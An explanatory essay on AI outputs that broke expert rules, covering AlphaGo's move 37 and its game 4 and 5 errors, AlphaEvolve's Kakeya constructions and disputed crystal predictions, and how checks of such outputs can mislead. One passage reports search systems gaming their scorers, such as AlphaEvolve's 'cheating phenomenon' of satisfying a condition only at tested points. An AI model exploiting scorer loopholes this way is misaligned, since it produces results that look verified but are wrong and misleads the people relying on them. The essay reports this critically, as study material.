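# AI outputs that defied expert rules: AlphaGo's move 37, discovered algorithms and disputed materials predictions

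## What it means to break an expert rule, and which checks can settle the matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that search many candidates sometimes produce a game move, an algorithm or a scientific prediction that specialists have reason to think is wrong. Some of these outputs proved right, and the specialists revised their views. Others were errors, and a few were correct but less new than their makers believed. In March 2016, expert commentators thought the Go program AlphaGo had made a mistake with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. In 2023, GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts crystals, listed TbSmF30, a compound of terbium, samarium and fluorine. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* that this compound "defies all the usual rules of valence" and is highly improbable.

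Both objections came from an expert rule, meaning a guideline, regularity or shared belief that specialists use to judge an answer without working it out in full. Specialists need such rules because nobody can read a game of Go out to its end or synthesise every proposed compound. These rules range from teaching aids to something close to a law of physics, and the firmer the rule, the more suspicion an output deserves for breaking it.

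### Four kinds of expert rule

Go proverbs are rules of thumb. According to one of the best known, a ponnuki, the diamond of four stones left after capturing a single stone, is worth 30 points. Go Magic's *15 Essential Proverbs Every Go Player Should Know* advises readers not to take the number literally, but to make a ponnuki whenever they can until they understand the exceptions well enough to break the rule. A player in the online thread *Favourite Go Proverbs?* adds that one has to decide in every situation whether a proverb applies. The people who teach these rules therefore expect strong players to break them, so a move against a proverb is weak evidence of a mistake, especially when the player is very strong.

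A record that people take for the best possible may still be beatable unless someone has proved that it is the best. Volker Strassen's method of 1969 multiplies two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 49 multiplications. This proves that 49 are enough, but only a proof of a lower limit could rule out 48. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In this Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites programs, and a program called the scorer grades candidate outputs during the search and decides which to keep. One problem asks for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that contain a line in every direction. In two dimensions, mathematicians have proved the exact minimum, which is 17 points for a 5×5 grid, so an output with 16 points must be wrong. In three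 dimensions, they had only a best known construction, and AlphaEvolve slightly improved on it.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems on the list and beat it on several. Georgiev and colleagues think it does best on constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics, but for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. An existing record is therefore evidence against an output that claims to beat it roughly in proportion to how hard people have already tried and failed to do so, and for many records they haven't tried very hard.

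Physical regularities are better supported, though less firmly than their usual wording suggests. Charge balance is the standard example. A chemist gives each element in a compound an oxidation state, which is the charge its atoms formally carry, and the charges have to add up to zero. Magnesium at +2 and oxygen at −2 balance in MgO but not in Mg2O. TbSmF30 would not balance either, with two metal ions at +3 and thirty fluoride ions at −1.

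How often real crystals pass depends on which oxidation states the chemist allows. Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*, found that 96.5% of a standard reference set passes if any feasible state is allowed. The share fell to 59.7% when they required, among other things, that each state make up at least half of its element's occurrences in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of inorganic crystals already determined. Among known perovskites, a large family of crystals, the share that passed fell from 90.7% under the loosest setting to 34.9% under the strictest. *MatterGen* (2023), a paper on a model that generates crystals, puts the charge-balanced share of newly discovered materials at only around 40%, compared with more than 80% a hundred years ago. The gap between 96.5%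 and 40% probably comes mostly from differences in the lists of oxidation states used for the two counts.

A compound that breaks the strict version is more likely to be unstable, but the break falls far short of settling whether any single compound is. Mastej and colleagues estimated how far machine-generated compounds lie above the convex hull, the lowest energies reachable by any mix of known compounds. A crystal on the hull should not decompose, and 0.1 electronvolts per atom above it is a common limit for calling a crystal metastable. Of the compounds that failed the strictest filter, 65% lay above that limit, compared with 38% of those that passed.

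Linus Pauling's rules for ionic crystals, which chemists have taught for nearly a century, are less reliable. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (Song, Law and Cheng, 2026) tested four of the five rules on 5,297 crystals known from experiment. The rule that a crystal contains few distinct kinds of site held for 81.6% of them. The rule against structures whose building blocks share edges and faces held for 11.3%. Only 6.5% satisfied all four rules, so a predicted crystal that breaks at least one has that in common with most real crystals.

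Hardness conjectures are unproved assumptions that no algorithm can solve a certain problem faster than a stated speed. Computer scientists have relied on them heavily. In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) recalls Scott Aaronson's remark that the best known of them, P ≠ NP, would by now count as a law of nature in other sciences, and tends to agree. But confidence in these conjectures was never uniform. In a table of personal estimates, reproduced in Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams gives P ≠ NP 80%, the Exponential Time Hypothesis 70% and its strong form 25%. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Aaronson (2026) reported in October that an OpenAI model had refuted it.

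A valid proof of the opposite overturns an assumption of this kind. But until someone has checked the proof, the long record of failed attempts makes a hidden error more likely than a correct result, so it is reasonable for a specialist to doubt the claim at first.

### Four claims about one output

People who announce a surprising output often conflate four claims, each of which can be true without the others: that the output is correct, that it is better than what was known, that it is new, and that it is useful.

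AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets in four dimensions are correct, as shown by a proof that Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, wrote and mathematicians checked by hand. Whether they improve on the best earlier construction is a close call, because the two leading terms of the formula for their size are the same and any gain comes in a smaller term. To judge novelty, Georgiev and colleagues compared the sets with those in an earlier paper, which they had not explicitly given the system. They found an exact match outside one three-dimensional part of the space and a fairly similar structure inside it. AlphaEvolve was more clearly useful on a neighbouring problem about Nikodym sets. Its construction was not the best possible, but the mathematicians simplified it by hand into one that beat the previous record, and Terence Tao gave the details in a separate paper.

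Cheetham and Seshadri make similar distinctions for crystals. They ask that a prediction be credible, meaning that someone could make the compound; novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of known compounds; and of some evident use. They would not call a compound a material until it shows a function. The first claim is hard to check for a Go move, because a correct move is one that does not worsen the result under perfect play, and nobody can compute perfect play on a full-sized board. In practice, players ask whether a move was better than the alternatives they can think of, which is the second claim.

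Whether a result is new has to be checked separately, by searching the earlier literature, since even a correct proof may be of a theorem that was already known. One matching paper refutes the claim of novelty, but if the search finds nothing, the claim remains provisional, because the same object may have been published under another formula or with another choice of variables.

### The checks in order of strength

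*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from the premise that it can be easier to test whether a candidate meets a set of requirements than to find one that does. This is why checks help. A machine can propose many candidates for people or programs to sort, though how useful the sorting is depends on the check.

An exact check is a finite calculation that proves an output has the claimed property, regardless of what produced it. For a Kakeya set in a particular grid, a program lists the points and confirms that the set contains a line in each direction. A claim about infinitely many grids needs a proof, and the most secure kind is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Even then, the formal statement may not express what people meant by it. The greater limitation is scope, since a reliable evaluator gives strong warrant for a result only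 in fields that have one, as *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out. Such evaluators exist for algorithms and proofs, but not for most of chemistry.

**Experiment.** Making the crystal and measuring it tests the prediction directly. A success is strong evidence if the measurement can distinguish the predicted crystal from closely related ones. A failure is harder to interpret because, as Mastej and colleagues note, the compound may have been implausible, or the chemists may only have taken the wrong route to it.

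**Simulation** of a crystal usually means density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum calculation of its energy. DFT is fast enough to run on a great many candidates, but it tests only what someone sets it up to test. Song and colleagues observe that routine energy calculations do not test whether the proposed arrangement of elements over the crystal's sites is chemically credible.

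**Testing on samples** means trying the output on some cases and hoping that the rest behave alike. When Deep Think derived a formula for the size of AlphaEvolve's sets, Georgiev and colleagues compared it with the actual sizes for several prime numbers, and a match gave them "some confidence". To gain "absolute confidence" in one three-dimensional case, they had another system, AlphaProof, translate the proof into Lean. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) likewise leaves it to the mathematician to get from success on a finite test set to a general statement. Software tests have the same weakness. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs, as less comprehensive than proof checkers and says they can pass wrong code. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using AI agents for economic theory, acknowledges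 that a numerical check with a single random seed could have missed an error, and that a reviewer's failure to break a claim does not certify it.

Winning a game shows that one side's overall play beat one opponent once. It is poor evidence about any single move, since a player can blunder and still win. Playing many games from the same position would give better evidence and would be a test on samples.

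**Expert opinion** comes last because an expert's first reaction is usually based on the rule that the output broke, so it adds little to the fact that the rule was broken. An expert working through the proof is a different kind of check, which belongs near the top of the order.

The order is a rough one. A careful simulation can be worth more than a sloppy experiment.

### Why a mostly reliable check can still mislead

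Suppose a system produces 1,000 rule-breaking outputs, of which 10 are right. If a check passes all 10 and 5% of the 990 wrong ones (about 50), then about 60 outputs pass and only about 17% of them are right. An exact check would pass only the 10 right ones.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *T* the chance that a right one passes and *F* the chance that a wrong one passes, then the share of passes that are right is *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*). With *p* at 1% and *T* at 100%, almost everything depends on *F*:

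| Wrong outputs that pass | Passes out of 1,000 | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | 17% |
| 1% | about 20 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 11 | 91% |
| None (exact check) | 10 | 100% |

Actual screens can have error rates much higher than 5%. Many crystal generators reject a structure only if two atoms are closer than 0.5 or 0.7 ångström. When Song and colleagues damaged real crystals by squeezing them, stretching them or swapping atoms, the 0.5 cutoff rejected 1.6% of the damaged crystals and the 0.7 cutoff rejected 3.2%. Their strictest set of rules rejected 87.9% and accepted 83.0% of the undamaged crystals. If it did as well on the thousand outputs above, about 128 would pass, and about 6% of those would be right. One or two of the ten right outputs would be wrongly rejected.

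The same effect appears in actual predictions of crystal stability. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) reported that 25–38% of the compounds that several models classified as stable were not, with a higher rate expected in real searches for new materials. Models have since improved, though unevenly. In an audit reported in *CrystalJev* (2026), DFT calculations confirmed 99% of one model's 1,000 most confident predictions of stability and 86% of another's.

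Repeating a fallible check need not help, because repetition averages out random errors but reinforces systematic ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which 40% of the outputs are right, and 60% of the wrong ones are of a kind that the check wrongly passes three times out of four. After a single run of the check, 56% of the outputs that pass are right. With a majority vote over very many runs, this falls to 50%, because the vote passes that kind of wrong output every time.

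A wider search makes matters even worse, because it usually adds wrong candidates much faster than right ones. If 10 outputs in a million are right, even a check that errs once in 10,000 will pass about 100 wrong ones. A system that searches hard against an imperfect scorer also keeps whatever scores well and builds on it, so it tends to find the scorer's errors. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is nowhere negative, and the scorer tests this at a thousand points. A function that dips below zero between those points may outscore every function that meets the condition, and the search will then build on it. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this in practice and called it a "cheating phenomenon". The loopholes they list include testing a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere. Song and colleagues, whose AI agents ran about two million evaluations of candidate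 rules for crystals, had to discard promising rules that exploited how the team had generated its damaged examples.

A sound scorer can also be a poor training target. Mastej and colleagues trained a crystal generator using a pass-or-fail test of charge balance and related rules as the reward. The pass rate rose from 83% to 94%, but the share of crystals that were metastable, unique and novel fell from 7.6% to 7.0%. Most outputs had passed the test before this training began, so the model had little left to learn from the reward.

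One partial remedy is to judge the final output by a check that the search never used. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), a study of language models that write code, selected answers with one set of tests and graded them with a more demanding set. Using the same tests for both would have hidden the failures it found. If the scorer is an exact check, the search has no scoring errors to exploit unless people misstated the problem.

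## AlphaGo's move 37 in 2016 and the evidence that it was sound

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19×19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. At the end, each side counts its stones and the empty points it has surrounded, and the higher total wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points as compensation. White received 7.5 points in the match between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). Lee had won 18 world championships. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

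A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper in which DeepMind described AlphaGo two months before the match. That leaves too many possible continuations to check a move exactly so early in a game, so the case for move 37 depends on weaker evidence, of which there is now a fair amount.

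### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

Players count lines inward from the edge of the board. Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge, because the edge closes off one side. Stones further in secure less territory but have more influence on the areas around them. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, give the traditional saying that there is influence on the fourth line, territory on the third and only defeat on the second.

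A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre. The opponent usually answers by pushing along underneath it, gaining territory at the edge while the attacker gains a wall facing the centre. Each push secures about two points if the enemy stone is on the third line, but about three if it is on the fourth, because the shoulder hit then has to go on the fifth. Most professionals thought three points per push was too much to give away for a wall of uncertain value.

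David Silver, the AlphaGo paper's first author, said in an interview that players learn from a very young age that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, reproduces the interview. But the rule was never absolute. On the day of the game, a contributor to emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* pointed out that the professional Takemiya had played even higher reducing moves when building a large centre, and would probably have approved of move 37.

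AlphaGo played Black in game 2, on March 10, 2016, and broke with custom twice before move 37. At move 13 it left a group of three stones at the bottom right without the usual extension along the edge. At move 15 it played a peep, a move that threatens to cut two enemy stones apart, much earlier than professionals would. Move 37, at P10 on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, was a shoulder hit against Lee's stone at Q11, on the fourth line.

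Lee could push along the fourth line at Q10 and take the territory expected under the rule, or turn toward the centre at P11. He thought for about 15 minutes and played P11. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), an essay written during the match, explains that Lee felt obliged to defend the upper part of the board. By the closing phase, White's boundary on that side had moved back two lines, to the second line. The programmer Anders Kierulf counted about 10 points of territory for Black there. In *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (2016), Kierulf credits how the shoulder hit at move 37 worked with the early peep and move 29, so the shoulder hit is hard to judge apart from the plan it belonged to.

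### Reactions during and after the game

Silver recalls that Go players were so shocked that they wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Another contributor to the forum thread had read that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves and compared it to the play of a fourth- or fifth-dan professional, well below the top rank of ninth dan. The contributor, whose report is second-hand, guessed that this move was the shoulder hit. A reply posted the same day suggested that the critics might have to reconsider. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, found the move strange at first and then beautiful.

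American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports Lee's comment at the press conference afterwards that White never seemed to be leading. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) adds that Lee called AlphaGo's game "near-perfect". Michael Redmond, a ninth-dan professional who commentated in English, found great beauty in the opening. Yoo Changhyuk, a ninth-dan Korean commentator, was less impressed and thought Lee lost because of late mistakes when short of time. All of them were judging the whole game, not move 37 in particular.

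### How AlphaGo selected a move

AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network with a search. One kind, the policy network, gives each possible move a probability. Silver and colleagues first trained it to predict the next move in games between people, and its top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time. They then trained a copy to win more often by playing it against earlier versions of itself. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

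They used this stronger copy to produce training data for the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The copy played 30 million games against itself, and the team took one position from each. An earlier network, trained on many positions from each human game, had memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions, because all the positions in a game share one result.

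In a match, AlphaGo used tree search, looking ahead through sequences of moves and spending most of its effort on the promising ones. Each simulation followed one sequence until it reached a position at the edge of what the search had covered. The value network estimated the value of that position, and a rollout played the game to the end with a much faster and cruder policy. The program averaged the two results, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and used this value to update the running average of every move along the sequence.

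At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move *a* with the highest score:

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the move's average result so far, and the rest is a bonus for moves that the search has tried less often. *P*(*a*) is the move's prior, the probability from the policy network, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, *N* is the total for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant. The bonus is proportional to the prior, shrinks each time the search tries the move, and grows slowly as the search tries other moves.

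Silver and colleagues took the priors from the network trained on human games because AlphaGo performed better with them, even though the self-play copy was the stronger player. They presume that people choose from a more varied set of promising moves. AlphaGo's search therefore began with the moves that people would consider, then stayed with them or moved to others depending on the results.

An invented example shows how a move that people almost never play can still win. Suppose there are only two candidates. The familiar move has a prior of 0.5 and a steady average of 0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. The unusual move has a prior of 0.0001, but any simulation that tries it returns 0.14, or 57%. Let *c* be 5, and let an untried move start with an average of 0.

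| Simulations so far | Score of the familiar move | Score of the unusual move | Move tried next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.050 | Familiar |
| 40,000 | 0.113 | 0.100 | Familiar |
| 50,000 | 0.111 | 0.112 | Unusual, for the first time |
| 50,001 | 0.111 | 0.196 | Unusual |
| 100,000 | 0.116 | 0.140 | Unusual, now the most tried |

The search does not try the unusual move in its first 50,000 simulations. Once it tries the move and gets a better result, it tries it more often, and by about 100,000 simulations the unusual move has the most visits. AlphaGo plays the most visited move, but it searches for longer whenever a different move has the best average result, which gives a move discovered late more time to gain visits. Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 rollouts a second for each processor thread, so a machine running 40 threads could do 50,000 in little more than a second.

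The real process was noisier, because half of each result came from a single rollout that ended in either a win or a loss. If the value network gave 0.14 and the first rollout ended in a loss, the move's average would start at −0.43. With the other numbers unchanged, the search wouldn't try the move again until about 4.5 million simulations, so a good move with a tiny prior can go unplayed because of one unlucky rollout.

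In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) concludes that the move was not inevitable, because chance affected both the training and the search. Bailey also found nothing in the AlphaGo paper to guarantee that the search tries every legal move at least once. The formula ensures that any move with a prior above zero is eventually tried, because an untried move's bonus keeps growing, but the player may run out of time first.

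A move can overcome a low prior without having a very high value, so Bailey's further inference that move 37 must have had one doesn't follow. In the example, an advantage of two percentage points is enough, given sufficient simulations and an ordinary first result.

Bailey also argues that the high value must have come from the value network, because the rollout policy had learned from human moves. This too is less certain than it sounds, because a rollout starts after the unusual move is on the board, so a policy that would never have chosen the move can still win from the resulting position. But the value network is the more likely source, since it had learned from self-play games that went beyond human habits.

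### What "1 in 10,000" measured

DeepMind said after the match that, based on its data, move 37 "had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". This is the best-known figure about the move, and History of Information reprints the statement. DeepMind gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game 4, the only game AlphaGo lost.

The figure is therefore an estimate of human behaviour. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning separately, and would have resigned if that estimate had fallen below about 10%.

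The figure also depends on whose games were in the data. The data in the 2016 paper were 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, an online site, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan there, mostly strong amateurs. In 35.4% of the games, one side started with a handicap. DeepMind didn't specify in its statement what data it used to produce the figure for the match, and the program had improved since the version in the paper. If the training games were of the same kind, "a human" means a strong online player, and a professional with Takemiya's taste might have been considerably more likely to play the move.

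The precision of the 1 in 10,000 figure is also doubtful. The network's 57.0% accuracy measures how often its first choice was right, but doesn't test whether moves it rates at 1 in 10,000 occur that often. The safest reading of the figure is "very rare among strong players".

Move 37 was unusual because AlphaGo's evaluation favoured it despite its low prior probability. The low probability alone was not remarkable, since about 325 points on the board were empty. If the ten most natural moves shared 99% of the probability, the others would average about 1 in 30,000 each, and nearly all of them would be bad moves.

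### Was it a good move?

AlphaGo's own evaluation is some evidence that move 37 was sound, because the program was so strong. The version in the 2016 paper had won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and an improved version then beat Lee. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, said after game 2 that AlphaGo's evaluation had pointed to victory from about the middle of the game, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. But AlphaGo plays whatever its search favours, so a good evaluation of move 37 adds little to the fact that AlphaGo played it. Its evaluations could also be wrong. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, according to *AlphaGo*, an online archive of its games.

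AlphaGo's win in game 2 is weak evidence that move 37 was sound. Of the game's 211 moves, 174 came after it, and AlphaGo won four of the five games in the match. A player that much stronger would probably have won game 2 even if the move had cost a point or two. Silver says the move made a pattern in the centre "that ended up winning the game". *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* denies that it won the game in analytical terms, since an expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards. But the essay also asks who could now check those human opinions apart from AlphaGo, whose own evaluation was reportedly steady in its favour over the closing phase, and in 2016 there was no good answer.

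DeepMind published detailed commentaries on all five games in September 2016. Fan Hui wrote them with Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, both ninth-dan professionals. The commentaries include AlphaGo's assessments as the games went on, according to Garlock (2016), *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*. Fan said the three had found AlphaGo's ideas "exciting and inspiring". The commentators were experts who worked carefully and had time to think, but their analysis was not independent of AlphaGo because they used its assessments and DeepMind published the work.

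Redmond returned to the game with Chris Garlock in the video *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020). One viewer credited Redmond with the first convincing explanation of a fight in the lower left, which the professional Takao Shinji had thought clearly good for White. Redmond argued that Black could use the stones there to squeeze White from the centre. This supports the view that people misjudged AlphaGo's central strategy in 2016, although it concerns a different part of the board.

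Later engines offer a better check because they are stronger than the professionals and had no part in choosing the move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (December 2019) reports that one such engine, KataGo, would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. This agreement is the strongest single piece of evidence that the move was sound.

Elf, another engine, was slightly less favourable. In *O Meien on AlphaGo* (2019), an online discussion of a professional's book about the program, the player Bill Spight posted Elf's verdicts on several moves of the game:

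| Move in game 2 | Loss in chance of winning, by Elf's estimate |
|---|---|
| Black 9, an approach to the lower left corner | 7 points |
| Black 15, the early peep | 5 points |
| White 16, Lee's reply to the peep | 10.5 points |
| Black 37, the shoulder hit | at most 4 points |
| White 40, a move into the centre | 1.5 points |

The losses are in percentage points. Elf's first choice at move 37 was E12, on the other side of the board, but Spight put the difference within the engine's margin of error. Uberdude, in *How is your positional judgement?*, suggests that in an even position, 10 percentage points on Elf's scale correspond to a mistake of roughly one point of territory. If that holds here, the shoulder hit lost at most about 0.4 of a point.

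Together, the two engines' evaluations make it very unlikely that move 37 was a serious mistake, but they don't show that it was the best move on the board. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if the engines were unrelated, since Go engines can misjudge the same positions.

O Meien, a ninth-dan professional, remained doubtful for longer than most. John Fairbairn summarised O's book, published in late 2017, for the same discussion. O thought move 37 was not really a normal shoulder hit, which reduces the opponent's territory but leaves a stone that may become weak and come under attack. This one didn't reduce much. O worked out what would have happened if White had pushed along the fourth line, as most professionals would have, and found nothing "in concrete terms" that was especially good for Black. But the early peep had ended up on a useful point, and the centre was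 beginning to look like Black's.

O was therefore reluctant to call AlphaGo's strategy in the centre correct. O thought the program had shown that it was possible to play that way, and that its moves were, in Fairbairn's paraphrase, "not bad moves" rather than superior ones. O reached this view before strong engines were widely available to check it, and it has held up rather well. When an engine rates the shoulder hit as playable but slightly behind another move, its evaluation is close to O's. Engine evaluations do contradict the strict form of the expert rule, which holds that a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives away too much.

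### How human play changed

Silver says that players now consider the fifth-line shoulder hit reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. Professionals described a broader change. The world champion Zhou Ruiyang says in Baker and Fan's article that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore".

The early corner invasion at the 3-3 point, where the third lines from the two edges cross, is a clearer case than move 37. Textbooks disapproved of it in the opening because the standard sequence gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo left out some of the standard exchanges, so it took the corner and conceded only moderate influence. By April 2017 at least one professional had tried this in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, had used AlphaGo's variation of another corner sequence in a tournament game and won.

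Shin, Kim and colleagues measured the change across the profession in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They collected more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations and compared the winning chances after the human move with those after KataGo's choice. A smaller shortfall meant a higher score. Move quality changed little in the 66 years before 2016, then rose substantially after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

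The researchers also recorded the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any previous game. After 2016, players suddenly began to make this move earlier in the game, although one would expect it to come later and later as the stock of old games grows.

In their regression, novel moves scored on average 0.61 lower on the quality index than comparable familiar moves before superhuman programs appeared. Afterwards, familiar moves scored 0.60 higher than before and novel moves 1.11 higher, which reduced the gap to about 0.09.

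Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, but memorisation can't account for all of the improvement they found. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. So did players' replies when an opponent departed from KataGo's choices.

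The measure is partly circular, though, because the study used KataGo to judge play, and after 2017 professionals could study with KataGo and similar programs. Players who absorbed a program's general preferences would score better even in positions they had never seen, even if some of those preferences were wrong. Since KataGo is much stronger than any professional, most of the measured gain is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because the study compares the years before and after 2016 without a comparison group of players who had no access to the programs. It also can't separate the influence of AlphaGo's games from that of daily practice with an engine, and it doesn't estimate the effect of move 37 alone.

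Professionals also copied moves that stronger programs no longer recommend. O reports that top players quickly took up the peep at move 15 of the same game. Elf rates it a minor error, and Uberdude, in *O Meien on AlphaGo*, writes that later versions of AlphaGo also rated it bad if White answers with a peep of its own. Lee instead gave the submissive reply, which Elf rates as a larger mistake than the peep.

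## Strange Go moves that were mistakes, 2016 to 2026

Three days after move 37, AlphaGo again played moves that commentators couldn't explain, but this time it lost. In the last game of the match, two days later, it seemed to break down in the same way but won. Its moves surprised experts in all three games, so they couldn't tell whether a move was good from how surprising it was.

### Game 4 and Lee's move 78

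Lee had White in game 4, on March 13, 2016. Google describes AlphaGo's position as strong until Lee played move 78 at L11, a wedge (a stone placed between two enemy stones). AlphaGo replied with move 79 at K10, which Demis Hassabis called a mistake on Twitter. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis added that the value network's estimate was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" only at move 87, eight moves after the mistake.

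AlphaGo's baffling moves were mistakes, but *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result* reports that commentators wondered at the time whether they were unusual strategies that would eventually succeed, as others had that week. Some of the later mistakes may have happened because every move looked almost certain to lose. Jane Street, the trading firm whose blog reports on the engine KataGo, notes that engines that maximize only the chance of winning "begin to behave extremely poorly" in that situation, because they score a narrow loss the same as a heavy one. That can't explain move 79, which AlphaGo played while its estimated chance of winning was still high.

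In an explanation reprinted by beSUCCESS, DeepMind said the program had "holes in its knowledge" that were hard to locate. A strong player might expose these gaps, which the team's internal tests were poor at finding.

AlphaGo had also given the wedge a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, so its search had probably spent very little time on the positions that followed. It took about a minute to reply, as usual. More time might not have helped, since its evaluation didn't fall until eight moves later.

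Lee's move was unsound. In apetresc's forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a contributor reported that Gu Li had called it divine, but that two commentators for the American Go Association couldn't make it work if Black answered correctly. The correct answer was L10, directly below the wedge. That move isn't exotic, but the professional An Younggil missed it while watching the game. Solomon and Kirby, two players in the thread, still thought the wedge was Lee's best choice because he was behind and needed complications.

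In 2018, an amateur gave the position to Leela Zero, an open-source engine that had learned by playing against itself. In about 5 million simulations, it never tried Lee's wedge. When the tester played it anyway, Leela Zero gave the same wrong reply as AlphaGo, move 79. It first differed from AlphaGo at move 83, and when it played both sides from there, Black won. This suggests that move 79 alone did not lose the game, although a single game by an engine that had missed both key moves is weak evidence. KataGo, a stronger engine, would have kept a comfortable lead after the wedge, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020).

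DeepMind gave both move 37 and move 78 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Later engines rate move 37 as good but can refute move 78, so that probability doesn't measure a move's quality.

### Game 5 and the group that died

Lee asked to play Black in game 5. Early on, AlphaGo got into a fight on the left side and lost a group of stones that it could apparently have saved. Michael Redmond thought move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. According to Google's summary, an early move seemed wrong but might have been a good new idea.

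In *Game 5*, his commentary for DeepMind, Fan Hui places the problem ten moves later, at move 58. Many live commentators had already found a strong continuation for White, but AlphaGo exchanged move 58 for Black's 59, and its group died. Fan calls the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game. But AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed. The dead stones still had some use, because they made White's next move, at the bottom of the board, work where it would have failed before. AlphaGo's estimate was above 70% by move 68, 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144. Lee resigned after move 280.

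AlphaGo probably gave up points it didn't need in this sequence. A program that maximises its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, has little reason to avoid that. The sequence was therefore neither a breakdown nor a new idea.

Fan's main evidence that AlphaGo was not confused is its steady estimate. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the estimate also stayed high for eight moves in game 4 while AlphaGo was misreading the position. White's use of the dead stones is better evidence, because a person can follow it on the board.

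### Why engines can agree and still be wrong

If AlphaGo's evaluation can fail like this, the natural remedy is to check its moves with other engines, as players have done for move 37. But the engines' agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two engines each misjudge 5% of positions. Both will be wrong about one position in 400 if their errors are independent, but about one in 20 if they misjudge the same positions, in which case the second engine adds nothing.

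Most strong engines are closely related. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo (called Elf in the discussions of move 37) all learned mainly by self-play, using variants of one method. They also share weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that many engines misjudge ladders even with thousands of simulations per move. A ladder is a long zigzag chase that beginners learn to read because each side has only one sensible move at a time. KataGo's developers solved the problem by adding a hand-written ladder reader, but this kind of fix is only possible for a weakness that somebody has noticed.

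Many players consider Problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, the hardest Go problem ever composed. Huge groups race to capture each other, and early choices matter 100 moves later. Every earlier engine, including KataGo, missed many of the key moves. The engines would have agreed in rejecting moves that people had worked out through years of study.

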